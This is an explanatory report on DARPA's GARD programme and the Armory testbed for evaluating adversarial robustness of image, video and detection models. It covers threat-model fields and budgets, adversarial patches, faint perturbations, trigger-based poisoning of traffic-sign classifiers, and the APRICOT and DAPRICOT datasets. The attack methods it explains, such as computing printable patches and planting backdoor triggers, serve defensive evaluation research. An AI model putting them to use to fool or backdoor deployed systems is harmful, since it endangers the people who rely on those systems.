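# Scenario-based frameworks for evaluating adversarial robustness across image, video and detection tasks

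## What a scenario-based robustness evaluation is and why it was built

A scenario-based robustness evaluation tests whether a machine-learning model keeps working when an attacker tries to make it fail. The tester specifies beforehand what the attacker wants, knows and can change, keeps the data and the model the same, and runs every defence under these conditions. The fullest collection of such tests comes with Armory, open-source software funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme.

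### A case: one patch on an overhead image

One of the older tests in the collection, which Armory's *Scenarios* dates to June 2020, evaluates a model that classifies overhead images of the ground by the kind of scene they show. The images come from NWPU RESISC-45, a public dataset with 45 classes of 700 images each, or 31,500 in all (author's arithmetic). Each class has 500 images for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the final test. The model is a DenseNet-121, a standard image network pretrained on the large ImageNet dataset, which Armory's developers trained further on the overhead images. Its *benign accuracy*, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, is 93%.

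The attacker may now add an *adversarial patch*, a visible pattern that is confined to one region of an image or scene and computed to cause errors. In this test the patch may cover up to a quarter of the picture, and its shape and position vary. It is also "universal", meaning that the attacker prepares one pattern ahead of time and uses it on every image, as someone would have to if they planned to print it and lay it on the ground. With the patch in place, the classifier's *robust accuracy*, which is its accuracy on attacked inputs, is 23%.

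The defence is JPEG compression, which the test applies to each image just before classification. A speaker in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) explains that the small alterations that fool a model tend to sit in a picture's high-frequency detail, which people barely notice and compression discards. On the patched images, though, the model scores 21% with compression, so the defence recovers none of the lost performance.

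Armory reports a second attack on the same classifier, a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, and there the result is quite different.

| Input | No defence | With JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93% | 92% |
| Universal patch | 23% | 21% |
| Universal faint perturbation | 6% | 40% |

Compression gains 34 points against the faint perturbation and loses two against the patch (author's arithmetic). Armory gives no sample size beside these figures, so the two-point loss may be noise, but the contrast between the rows is too large to be. It probably arises because a patch is large and coarse, and compression preserves large, coarse features. A researcher who tested only one of these attacks could have judged JPEG compression either a promising defence or a useless one, depending on the attack.

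### The terms the case relies on

Both attacks are *evasion attacks*, which change an input at test time but not the model. A *poisoning attack* changes the training data so that the resulting model makes errors. In Armory's traffic-sign test, for example, the attacker adds a small trigger to between 1% and 30% of the training images of one class and relabels them as another class. The trained model then behaves normally except on signs with the trigger.

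The limit of a quarter of the image is a *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. How testers measure it depends on the attack. They use area for a patch and usually a norm, such as the largest change to any single pixel, for a faint perturbation. Armory's speech-recognition test uses a signal-to-noise ratio, which must stay above 20 decibels.

What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker may change. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including all its weights. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker doesn't even have that access, but computes the change on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one. Sources use these terms differently. DARPA's 2019 call for GARD proposals uses "blind" for transfer attacks, while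 the overhead-image test uses "black-box" for an attack computed on a held-back substitute.

The right-hand column of the table comes from what Armory calls a *grey-box attack*. The testers computed the patch and the perturbation on the undefended classifier and then applied them to the defended one. So the 40% applies to an attacker who doesn't know that the images will pass through a JPEG step. An *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, would very likely lower that figure, but the table doesn't show by how much.

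A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A *scenario* combines a threat model with one task, one dataset, one model and a set of metrics. The model that comes with the scenario is the *baseline model*, which gives teams a common starting point. Armory supplies it already trained so that teams can spend their time on the defence, but they may replace it if their defence needs a different network. The *baseline defence* is a simple, known method that new defences have to beat, here JPEG compression. The *harness* is the software that loads the scenario, runs the attack and defence, and records the scores.

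### Why nobody could compare published defences

Without shared scenarios, the inventor of a defence makes all of these choices alone, including the choice of network, which is the easiest to check. The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a study comparing many defences, lists the network used by each one. Among the defences for CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs, one uses a very simple five-layer network, another uses a VGG network, two use a 34-layer Wide ResNet, and one combines three 110-layer networks. If the defence on the large network scores higher than the defence on the five-layer one, part of the gap comes from the network, and a reader cannot work out how much from the two scores alone.

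Budgets also differ, and a defence can depend closely on the budget. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the call for proposals that set up the programme, uses the example of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs. DARPA accepts that this works against any attack algorithm whose perturbations stay within the chosen size. But the size is measured in one particular way, and an attacker whose change is small by another measure gets through. Two papers that report success under different measures have therefore not tested the same thing.

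Researchers who propose a defence also choose the attacks used to test it, and a weak attack makes any defence look stronger than it is. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) says that tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use, and it warns against relying only on weak methods such as FGSM, which alters the image in a single step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines how much can be missed when researchers evaluate their own defences. Its researchers took thirteen defences whose papers already contained a robustness evaluation, read each paper and its source code for possible weak points, and built new attacks to fit. In most cases they looked for a better quantity for the attack to optimise, chose a method of optimising it, and repeated both steps as they learned from each attempt. They criticise how the defences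 were tested, but do not regard the underlying techniques as worthless.

The remaining problem was a lack of suitable data. DARPA said in its call that much of the work on still images used datasets too simple to test a large defence properly. There was hardly any shared data for attacks in the physical world. *APRICOT* (2019) introduced a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings, which its creators believed to be the first public collection of its kind. They argue that research on detecting or defeating these attacks is difficult without such a benchmark.

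Shared attack code already existed. The 2020 survey lists five libraries and platforms that researchers could download, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). An attack library saves its users a lot of programming, but they still choose the task, the model and the budget, and differences in those choices made the results incomparable.

### What GARD set out to do

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019. Its press notice, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), used an already standard example, in which a few visual alterations to a stop sign led a model of the kind found in self-driving cars to read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though any driver would still read the sign correctly. According to the notice, existing defences protected against attacks that their designers had specified in advance but failed against others.

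The programme's three objectives, set out in the call for proposals, were to create a theoretical foundation for defensible AI, to develop general defence algorithms, and to build and apply a scenario-based evaluation framework. The framework was meant to show which defence is most effective "in a particular situation, given available resources", so the best defence may differ between scenarios.

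DARPA justified the framework by arguing that current evaluations "often focus on simplistic measures that are less relevant to security". It does not name the measures, but the factors it lists as neglected suggest what it meant. Most research altered a digital image that was already inside the system, whereas a real attacker may put stickers on a street sign and so bypass any defence that guards only the digital input. Attack papers often assumed unlimited computing resources, and they dealt much more with classifiers than with systems that locate objects or predict what comes next. Accuracy under tiny pixel changes is a valid measurement, but it is little help to someone who has to protect a camera on a road. GARD therefore planned to give each scenario its own threat model, limits on attack and defence, and priorities among the metrics. Two main scores, DFOM and DIBD, would measure how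 much lost accuracy a defence restores and how that compares with the baseline defence.

The plan ran for 48 months in three phases. The first lasted 12 months and dealt with single sensors, such as one camera or one microphone. The second lasted 18 months and added several sensors of the same kind. The third, also 18 months, combined different kinds of sensors and introduced defences that adapt while they operate. Every team working on defences had to cover still images and either audio or video. DARPA wanted at least one test in the physical world in each phase, along with digital or simulated tests.

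Attacks were to grow stronger on the same timetable, with white-box attacks among the additions in the third phase. DARPA told bidders to assume a kickoff date of 1 December 2019, which would have put the start of that phase in June 2022 (author's arithmetic). However, the overhead-image scenario of June 2020 already provides for white-box and adaptive attacks.

DARPA also distinguished adversarial robustness from robustness to ordinary noise, and left noise out of scope. An engineer who worries about bad weather or a dirty lens can ignore an input that random noise would almost never produce, but an attacker can produce that input every time. DARPA also excluded military datasets and attacks on government systems because it regarded GARD as basic research, and the scenarios were not to imitate any particular weapon or sensor in service.

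### Separate builders, separate testers and published attacks

DARPA divided GARD's contractors into those who worked on theory and defences and those who built the testbed. It expected to fund several teams for the first job and one for the second. An organisation could submit proposals for both, but if DARPA selected it for theory or defences, it could not work on the testbed. According to the call, this rule was meant to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the test results objective. The testbed team also had to supply the reference attacks and program the baseline defences against which DARPA would score every new one, so a company with its own defence under test would gain from a weak baseline.

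A third party, the Government Evaluator, designed the scenarios and ran the evaluations on the contractor's testbed, which it was allowed to add to. DARPA did not offer this role to bidders. The call gives no separate reason for this arrangement, but it meant that the company that wrote the software did not decide alone what the defences would face. DARPA also invited all teams to join the discussion of scenarios and promised them ample notice before each evaluation, which helps a team prepare a serious entry but also lets it tune its defence to the announced test.

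The rule on attacks was stricter, in that GARD would use only published attacks and contractors were not to invent new ones for their research. The testbed team would add attacks as they were published during the four years and adapt them where a scenario required it, for instance to the physical world or to black-box conditions.

DARPA gives no reason for this rule. It makes results easier to compare, because anyone can look up a published attack and repeat the test. However, a good score shows resistance only to the attacks known at the time. The rule is also in some tension with the case for adaptive attacks, since *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* needed a new attack for each defence it examined. Such tailoring could count as adapting a published attack or as inventing a new one, depending on how extensive it is, and the call does not define the boundary. A later DARPA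 programme puts far more emphasis on attacks. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the formation of a dedicated AI red team.

### Armory and the release of December 2021

This arrangement produced Armory, a testbed developed by Two Six Technologies, a company in Arlington, Virginia. On 21 December 2021 DARPA announced that Armory and several companion resources were open to everyone, and credited the work to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government), the University of Chicago and Google Research.

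IBM contributed ART, the attack library. ART was older than GARD, and Bruce Draper, who by then managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD "made it better". Armory draws heavily on ART for its attacks and for the code that connects them to models, and DARPA (2021) says that Armory also uses datasets and scenarios from MITRE. The APRICOT photographs were part of the release. Google Research contributed "test dummies", which are defences that represent common ideas and are known to be broken. Researchers can practise on them and learn how a defence that looks sound fails under a proper evaluation, before evaluating their own. DARPA does not say which piece came from the University of Chicago.

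Draper justified releasing all this for free by comparing it with cryptography, where open attempts to break a system have improved the technology. In the same announcement, DARPA described a common failure of current defences, in which developers believe a defence will hold across a range of attacks but even a minor deviation defeats it. Armory lets developers look for such deviations themselves by altering a scenario and running it again.

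Separate teams built the defences. Intel, for example, worked with Georgia Tech in the first phase on object detectors for still images and video. Their approach used coherence in space, time and meaning, that is, whether the objects a detector reports fit together within an image and from one frame to the next.

Armory's scenarios have expanded well beyond overhead images and now include video classification, object detection, pedestrian tracking in simulated streets, speech recognition, and several forms of poisoning. Two Six Technologies says in the notes to *Armory-library*, a successor package, that development of the original GARD version has stopped and that its repository would be archived during 2024. The successor, which also has US Army funding, offers the same kind of evaluation to users outside the programme.

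## Writing the threat model down as a scenario

Each Armory scenario starts as a short written description with fixed headings for the system and its setting, the adversary's objective, the operating environment, the adversary's capabilities and resources, and the metrics. The headings are nearly the same for photographs, speech and video, but the content under them varies a good deal, and in places the developers left out something a tester needs.

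### The fields and what each one excludes

The description of the system gives its purpose and, in many scenarios, the person monitoring it. For the overhead images of RESISC-45, the system is a real-time scene classifier with a human operator who monitors it passively or not at all. This excludes settings where an analyst studies each picture before anyone acts on the label. In the traffic-sign poisoning test, the system needs continuous training, and its owner buys or collects data from sources that are not fully trustworthy, such as the internet. This detail explains how an attacker could get altered pictures into the training set.

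The attacker's objective can be untargeted, meaning any error counts as success, or targeted, meaning only one particular wrong answer does. Armory gives a motive for each. An untargeted attacker of the overhead-image classifier wants to evade detection, and a targeted one wants to draw attention or resources to scenes of no interest. If a patch makes the classifier label an airport as a beach, an untargeted attacker has succeeded, but an attacker who wanted "harbour" has failed. The RESISC-45 scenario lists its universal patch as a targeted attack, but its primary metrics don't include a rate of targeted success. The published 23% is the share of patched images that the model still classifies correctly, so it doesn't show how often the attacker got the intended answer.

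The operating environment covers when the attacker works, in what medium and with what knowledge. Armory's attackers generally prepare offline, which excludes someone who has to react to a live camera feed. "Digital" attacks change a file. "Physical-like" attacks use software to insert a patch into a scene, with recorded lighting data to make it look printed and physically placed there. This field also determines whether the attacker must use one pattern for all inputs or can compute a new one for each. In the video scenario, built on the UCF101 collection of human action videos, the developers assume that the attacker made the video and can tailor the attack to it before distribution.

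Under "capabilities and resources", the scenarios specify the kind of change the attacker may make and its maximum size, but none limits computing time or the number of queries. DARPA had required researchers to measure the resources and time that every algorithm uses. Armory addresses this through its metrics, which in the RESISC-45, speaker-identification and traffic-sign scenarios include the computation used by attack and defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes attacks on seven published defences, rejects artificial limits on an attacker's computation because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. This argument for measuring computation without capping it is convincing for attackers who prepare offline, as Armory's do, but would be less so for an attacker with only seconds to act.

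The metrics determine what counts as damage. An object detector can miss an object, put it in the wrong place or report one that isn't there, so the xView scenario for satellite images uses average precision, which reflects all three errors. The tracking scenario, set in streets from the CARLA driving simulator, uses mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover.

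The table fills in the fields for five scenarios, following the edition of Armory's documentation that runs to January 2022.

| Field | RESISC-45 images (June 2020) | UCF101 video (July 2021) | xView detection (July 2021) | CARLA tracking (January 2022) | Traffic-sign poisoning (December 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and setting | Real-time classifier of overhead scenes; operator watches passively or not at all | Classifier of actions in video; operator watches passively or not at all | Detector that locates and names objects in satellite images; no operator mentioned | Tracker that follows pedestrians; no operator mentioned | Sign classifier in continuous training on less trustworthy data |
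| Objective | Any error, or one chosen class | Any error | Disable detection | Degrade tracking | One chosen class |
| Operating environment | Offline, digital; one pattern for all images; black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks | Offline, digital; a new change for each video; adaptive attacks | Offline, digital and physical-like; adaptive attacks | Offline, digital and physical-like; adaptive attacks | Offline, digital; black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks |
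| Capabilities and resources | Changes not obvious at a quick glance; patch up to 25% of the image | Changes not obvious at a quick glance, or visible but unsuspicious patches; no number | Patch under 100x100 pixels | One constant patch in every frame, in the size and shape of a green screen | Changes not obvious at a quick glance, or visible but unsuspicious triggers; altered share of one class: 1–30% or 20–80%, depending on the attack |
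| Primary metrics | Accuracy, costs, size of change | Accuracy, attack budget | Average precision, patch size | Mean IoU | Accuracy, backdoor success rate, costs, fairness |

### The person watching the system

How closely a person is assumed to monitor the system explains much of what the attacker may do. In the overhead-image scenario, the attacker may make changes that are "non-overtly perceptible under quick glance", because a human at most monitors the classifier passively. The attacker would need to make far subtler changes if an analyst examined every picture closely, but could paint over the whole image if nobody looked. The speaker-identification scenario has an equivalent rule for sound, where the change must not be obvious to someone half listening.

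The video scenario is more permissive because the attacker may also use patches that a viewer can see but would not find suspicious. One of its attacks puts a pattern in a border around the frame, presumably because viewers are used to videos with borders. The RESISC-45 scenario does not include this permission, yet it allows a patch covering a quarter of the picture, which anyone would notice. These two provisions are consistent only if nobody looks at the images, a possibility the scenario's description allows.

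The xView and CARLA scenarios don't mention an operator. In both, the patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, as long as it fits the permitted space.

People can notice a poisoning attack in the training data or when the system is running. The traffic-sign scenario assumes only that someone may passively monitor the classifier, and doesn't specify whether anyone checks the training data. This matters because checking the labels could expose one of the scenario's two attacks but not the other. Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) uses "source class" for the images that the attacker wants the model to get wrong and "target class" for the answer the attacker wants. The dirty-label attack relabels source-class images as the target class, so someone comparing images with labels would find stop signs marked as speed limits. The clean-label attack adds the trigger to target-class images and faintly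 alters them to weaken their natural features, so that the model comes to rely on the trigger. These images keep their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

### Limits that do not convert into one another

RESISC-45 allows a patch to cover 25% of the image. So2Sat, a scenario that classifies local climate zones from radar and optical images, limits the patch to less than 15%, and xView requires it to be smaller than 100x100 pixels. The speech-recognition limit of 20 decibels means that the speech must have at least 100 times the power of the added noise (author's arithmetic).

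The patch limits are the easiest to compare, but the comparison still depends on image size. The xView images come in three sizes, and a patch of 100x100 pixels covers 11% of a 300x300 image but only 4% of a 500x500 image (author's arithmetic). If xView used the RESISC-45 limit, the patch on the 500x500 image could measure 250x250 pixels. In the CARLA scenarios, the size of the green screen in each scene determines the limit, so it has no fixed value.

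Comparing a patch with a faint change is harder. The clean-label attack on traffic signs may change each pixel by at most 16/255 of its full range. Changing all N pixels in an image by that amount gives a Euclidean size (the square root of the summed squares) of about 0.06 × √N. A patch that changes a quarter of the pixels by their full range has a size of 0.5 × √N, about eight times as much (author's arithmetic). Euclidean size can therefore be used to compare the two changes, but it doesn't indicate how much harm to expect. On the overhead images, the faint perturbation did more damage than the patch.

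The speech limit also differs because it is relative to the recording. The attacker can add more noise when the speaker is louder, whereas the pixel limit is the same for dark and bright pictures. In poisoning, the most important limit is how much data the attacker can alter, which has no equivalent in evasion.

A tester can therefore reuse the fields for a new task but has to choose the budget again each time, and a poor choice can make the test uninformative. In Armory's results for So2Sat, for example, the baseline model is 58.3% accurate without an attack. A patch over 5% of either the radar or the optical image, a third of the permitted maximum, reduces accuracy over 1,000 test images to zero, with or without JPEG compression. Patches of 10% and 15% give the same results. A test with a limit this high may not distinguish a modest defence from a useless one, because both could score zero.

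### Where the standard form was incomplete

For the two scenarios dated June 2020, overhead images and speaker identification, the developers told evaluators to use their "own judgement" in limiting the size of the perturbation, provided people would not readily notice it. One evaluator could follow this instruction with a limit of 4/255 and another with 16/255, and their robust accuracies would not be comparable. Armory's documentation doesn't give the limit alongside its own results for the faint perturbation.

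Without a stated budget, it is also impossible to settle whether an attack has broken a defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to testing defences, that an attack must stay within the defence's stated threat model. If the inventor claims that a defence resists changes of Euclidean size up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds under a different measure is useful research but does not break the defence, because the inventor never claimed protection against it. When the budget is a matter of judgement, the inventor can always reply that the attacker went too far.

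The scenarios that the developers updated in July 2021 are better in this respect, since those for speech, So2Sat and xView all have numerical limits. The UCF101 video scenario still has none among its capabilities, although its results list the patch areas tested (10%, 15% and 20%). The wording of the limits isn't always exact either. Armory reports results for 15% patches on So2Sat, 100x100-pixel patches on xView and speech at 20 decibels, but the limits say "less than" or "greater than" these values, which excludes the values themselves.

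The later edition of Armory's documentation, with entries up to October 2022, specifies less of the threat model. It no longer mentions the human operator, and it drops the capabilities field for image classification, UCF101, So2Sat, xView, speech and poisoning, along with the limits of 25%, 15%, 100x100 pixels and 20 decibels. The field remains in the CARLA scenarios and in DAPRICOT, a set of photographs with green screens for patches. A reorganisation of the software probably explains the change. RESISC-45 now shares one general image-classification scenario with two academic datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and no single budget would suit all three. The configuration file for each run still contains the attack settings, but a reader can't tell from them whether a stronger attack would have been allowed.

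In one case, the permitted attack changed. In January 2022, the attacker of the CARLA detector that combines colour and depth images could alter only the colour channels. By October 2022, the attacker was expected to alter both colour and depth. Scores from the two versions therefore measure robustness to different attackers, though the scenario kept much the same name.

In Armory's poisoning scenarios, the setting "fraction_poisoned" means a share of the source class in a dirty-label attack, but a share of the entire dataset in Witches' Brew, another poisoning attack. If the 43 traffic-sign classes were all the same size, 10% of one class would be only 0.23% of the data (author's arithmetic). If two researchers both report "10% poisoned", the amounts they poisoned could differ by a factor of 43, though the gap shrinks once the software reaches its limit, which is the size of the target class.

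*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) addresses such gaps by going through a threat model one dimension at a time, checking whether it limits the attacker on that dimension, and marking the dimension as omitted if it doesn't. An unstated limit is still an assumption, and it may be unrealistic. The procedure would reveal several omissions in Armory's later edition that a reader of the earlier edition could fill in.

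### How the fields compare with published guidance

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses the same division for image classifiers. In Armory, the objective field corresponds to goals, the operating environment field includes the attacker's knowledge along with timing and medium, and the capabilities field keeps its name. Armory also adds the setting and the observer, which let a reader judge whether the rest of the scenario is plausible.

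Their main reason for requiring a threat model is that a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable. An attacker without limits could flip bits in the network's weights or change the picture so much that it shows something else, and then every defence fails trivially. Small changes offer a way out, because they shouldn't alter the right answer. In their notation, x is the original input, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, and the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. For a model f with loss L, meaning the size of its error relative to the correct answer y, one measure of robustness is

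E[ max L(f(x′), y) ],

in which the maximum covers every x′ within the budget and E is the average over the data. Calculating this maximum exactly is usually intractable, so testers run attacks to approximate it.

Carlini and colleagues base their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the designer assumes the enemy knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input would meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output would fail the second, because an attacker could find it by subtraction.

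The adaptive attacks promised for Armory are consistent with this principle, but its published figures for JPEG compression on the overhead images are not. Those figures come from grey-box attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, since resisting one is the bare minimum. If testers run an adaptive attack on a new defence and compare the result with the published JPEG figure, the new defence may look worse than it is because it faced a harder test.

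The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a broader scheme. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make the system unavailable to its users, to violate its integrity by causing wrong outputs, and to compromise privacy. The six capabilities are:

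- control of training data
- control of the model
- control of test data
- control of source code
- access to the model through queries
- a "label limit", which restricts the attacker's control over training labels

The classification does not depend on the type of data, which supports using one set of fields for images, sound and video. All five scenarios in the table concern integrity, including xView, where "disabling" the detector means making it give wrong answers. DARPA had excluded privacy and data theft from GARD. In the four evasion scenarios, the attacker must control test data. In the traffic-sign attacks, the attacker must control both training and test data, and the label limit also applies to the clean-label version.

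NIST and Armory define attacker knowledge slightly differently. In NIST's terms, as Vassilev and colleagues define them, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture without its parameters, and the white-box category already includes adaptive attacks. Armory's grey-box attacker knows everything except the defence, so a reader who applies NIST's definition to an Armory grey-box result will misjudge what the attacker knows.

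The taxonomy also cannot replace a scenario, because it lists six capabilities without quantities, which is enough to classify attacks but not to run a test. Control of test data, for example, covers both changing one pixel and placing a patch over a quarter of the image. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) makes the same criticism of research in general, which often treats knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent.

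### Whether a small, bounded change is a realistic attack

Much of the research on defences had used norms to measure robustness. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers followed much the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

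"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes five levels of freedom for the attacker. At the strictest level, the attacker receives an input and must change it undetectably. At the second, the changes may be visible but must preserve the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match may crop the picture to escape automatic detection, and the viewers don't mind because they want the attack to succeed. At the third level, the attacker may create any input that looks unsuspicious, such as a disguise that has to pass a security guard. At the fourth, the input only has to carry certain content, as spam has to carry its advertisement. At the fifth, the attacker may use any input, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

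On this scale, Armory's video scenario restricts the attacker more than its description implies. Someone who makes a video can choose what to film and how to edit it, but the test only lets the attacker modify an existing video from UCF101. The boxing example also shows that Armory accounts for only one kind of observer, a person who might notice the attack and object to it.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that norms measure visibility either. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images the change is large under any of the usual norms. How much people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for differences. Armory's "quick glance" accounts for this, although it doesn't give a number of seconds.

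Their best-known objection is that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign has easier options than computing a subtle pattern, which takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual model. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down works every time. The visible patches in the xView and CARLA scenarios avoid the objection to invisible changes but not this one. The attacks listed for those scenarios don't include a plain cover of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from the computed pattern and how much from hiding part of the scene.

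Evidence from actual attacks supports this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the position of Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient shows how to change an input to increase the model's error. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues describes one of the cases studied by Apruzzese's team, a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the team found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The NIST report also describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

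However, the phishing sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. It would have missed an optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong, so the study can show that simple attacks are common but not that sophisticated ones are absent. The absence of known cases in one field also doesn't mean there are none in others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection, where traffic features constrain one another and outsiders can't easily query the system. An attacker with a printed patch and a freely downloadable detector faces fewer obstacles.

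Some critics go further and question the emphasis on robust models. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that algorithmic defences have not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violate their assumptions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, while academics carried out others without malice and nobody else had an evident reason to attempt them.

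Carlini and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and, citing Gilmer's paper, say that it doesn't match real threats perfectly. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. They defend the model as well defined, since two laboratories that use the same norm and ε are testing the same claim, whereas they may disagree about what looks suspicious. The test is also easy to apply to new systems. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) applied a standard bounded attack to two models that answer questions about images, and found that the model with lower ordinary accuracy lost less accuracy under attack.

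Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, but that withstanding small changes doesn't guarantee it will withstand those attackers. The second claim is well supported. For example, JPEG compression on the overhead images helped against the faint perturbation but not against the patch. The first claim holds when the realistic attacker can do everything the bounded one can. An attacker with a sticker can't, because a sticker changes one region strongly and leaves the other pixels alone, so a model could fail against faint noise over the whole image and still cope with stickers.

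Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what the test is for. Carlini and colleagues list reasons for studying robustness that don't involve an attacker, such as finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. A norm is adequate for that kind of search. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly direct their criticism at work that claims to improve security. GARD made that claim, so its scenarios need a plausible attacker as well as an exact budget. The xView scenario of July 2021 comes fairly close to meeting both requirements, with a patch that someone could print and a limit that anyone can check. The overhead-image scenario of June 2020 describes its attacker in more detail, but it leaves the evaluator to set the limit for the faint perturbation.

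## Choosing the data, the baseline model and the baseline defence

When a scenario allows printable patches, the testers have to add them to their images. The simplest way is to paste them over the pixels, but a pasted patch stays bright even in shadow, and it reaches the model without passing through a camera. Armory offers three more realistic options: photographs of printed patches (APRICOT), green screens that software fills with a patch (DAPRICOT), and scenes from the CARLA driving simulator.

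### Photographs of printed patches

MITRE's researchers began APRICOT by computing 60 patches, one for each combination of ten object categories, two shapes and three object detectors. The categories, such as person, cat and suitcase, come from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there.

A pattern computed for a single digital image usually fails in print, because a camera sees it from another angle and in different light. The researchers therefore used a method called Expectation over Transformation, which looks for the patch that works best on average over many simulated views:

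p̂ = arg min E[ L(f(t(x, p)), y′) ]

Here p is a candidate patch, x a background photograph, t a random change in the patch's position, size and rotation, f the detector, and y′ the false answer the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the detector gives that answer, and E is the average over backgrounds and changes. *APRICOT* allows each patch to rotate through a full circle and fill between 5% and 50% of the picture.

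The APRICOT patches were printed about ten inches across on matte card, and 20 volunteers photographed them with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer received three patches at random and was told to visit at least five public places and vary the distance and angle. The 1,011 photographs each contain one patch, which generally fills about 2% of the picture. The card is bent in about a quarter of them. This variety makes APRICOT a good test of whether a patch still works outside a laboratory.

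However, APRICOT's patches are fixed. MITRE computed them in 2019 against three undefended detectors, so they test a new defence only against a transfer attack. A defence could score well by learning to recognise these patches, then fail against a new patch computed against that defence. DARPA said in December 2021 that APRICOT "lets users project things in 3D", but that description doesn't fit a set of finished photographs.

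The photographs also have no unattacked counterparts, as Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* notes, so a tester can't measure how much a patch reduced accuracy in the same scene. MITRE suggests mixing in ordinary COCO images, which brings the attacked share down to about 2.5%. This helps test a defence for false alarms, but it still doesn't let a tester compare the same scene with and without the patch.

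### Green screens and simulated streets

DAPRICOT (Dynamic APRICOT) solves the problem of fixed patches. Its 15 scenes contain green screens in three shapes, at three distances and three heights, seen from three camera angles, which makes 1,215 images (author's arithmetic). The attack computes a new patch against the model and defence being tested. The software then uses the scene's lighting data to correct the patch's colours and inserts it over the screen. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares this method with other ways of inserting a patch. It reports that the patch blends in better than a pasted one but still leaves visible artefacts, and that the method can't wrap a pattern around a solid object.

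Sources disagree about where the DAPRICOT images come from. Liu and colleagues say that its makers used CARLA, and they cite *Physical Adversarial Attacks in Simulated Environments* by Threet, Busho and colleagues (2021) for it. Armory mentions natural lighting data, but not CARLA, in connection with DAPRICOT. The images measure 756 by 1,008 pixels, exactly a quarter of the width and height of an upright picture from a common type of 12-megapixel phone camera. This suggests that they are photographs, but doesn't prove it.

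For the simulated scenes, Liu and colleagues at Intel and MITRE describe a tool that collects data from the CARLA simulator. The user writes a configuration file that sets the weather, time of day, traffic, crowds and sensors, and the tool saves the images with exact labels. The same file and random seed reproduce the same data. The simulator can also place a colour camera and a depth camera at exactly the same point, which is very difficult with real equipment.

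The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can change one condition at a time. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a defence that removes a patch by masking out the background. It works while the camera is still, but a slight camera movement makes it largely ineffective. Testing this on a real street would require refilming the scene under nearly identical conditions, whereas in CARLA it takes one configuration change. Attackers also benefit from being able to vary the scene. In another example, a patch computed on ten varied videos works much more widely than one computed on a single video of a pedestrian, which works only in that video.

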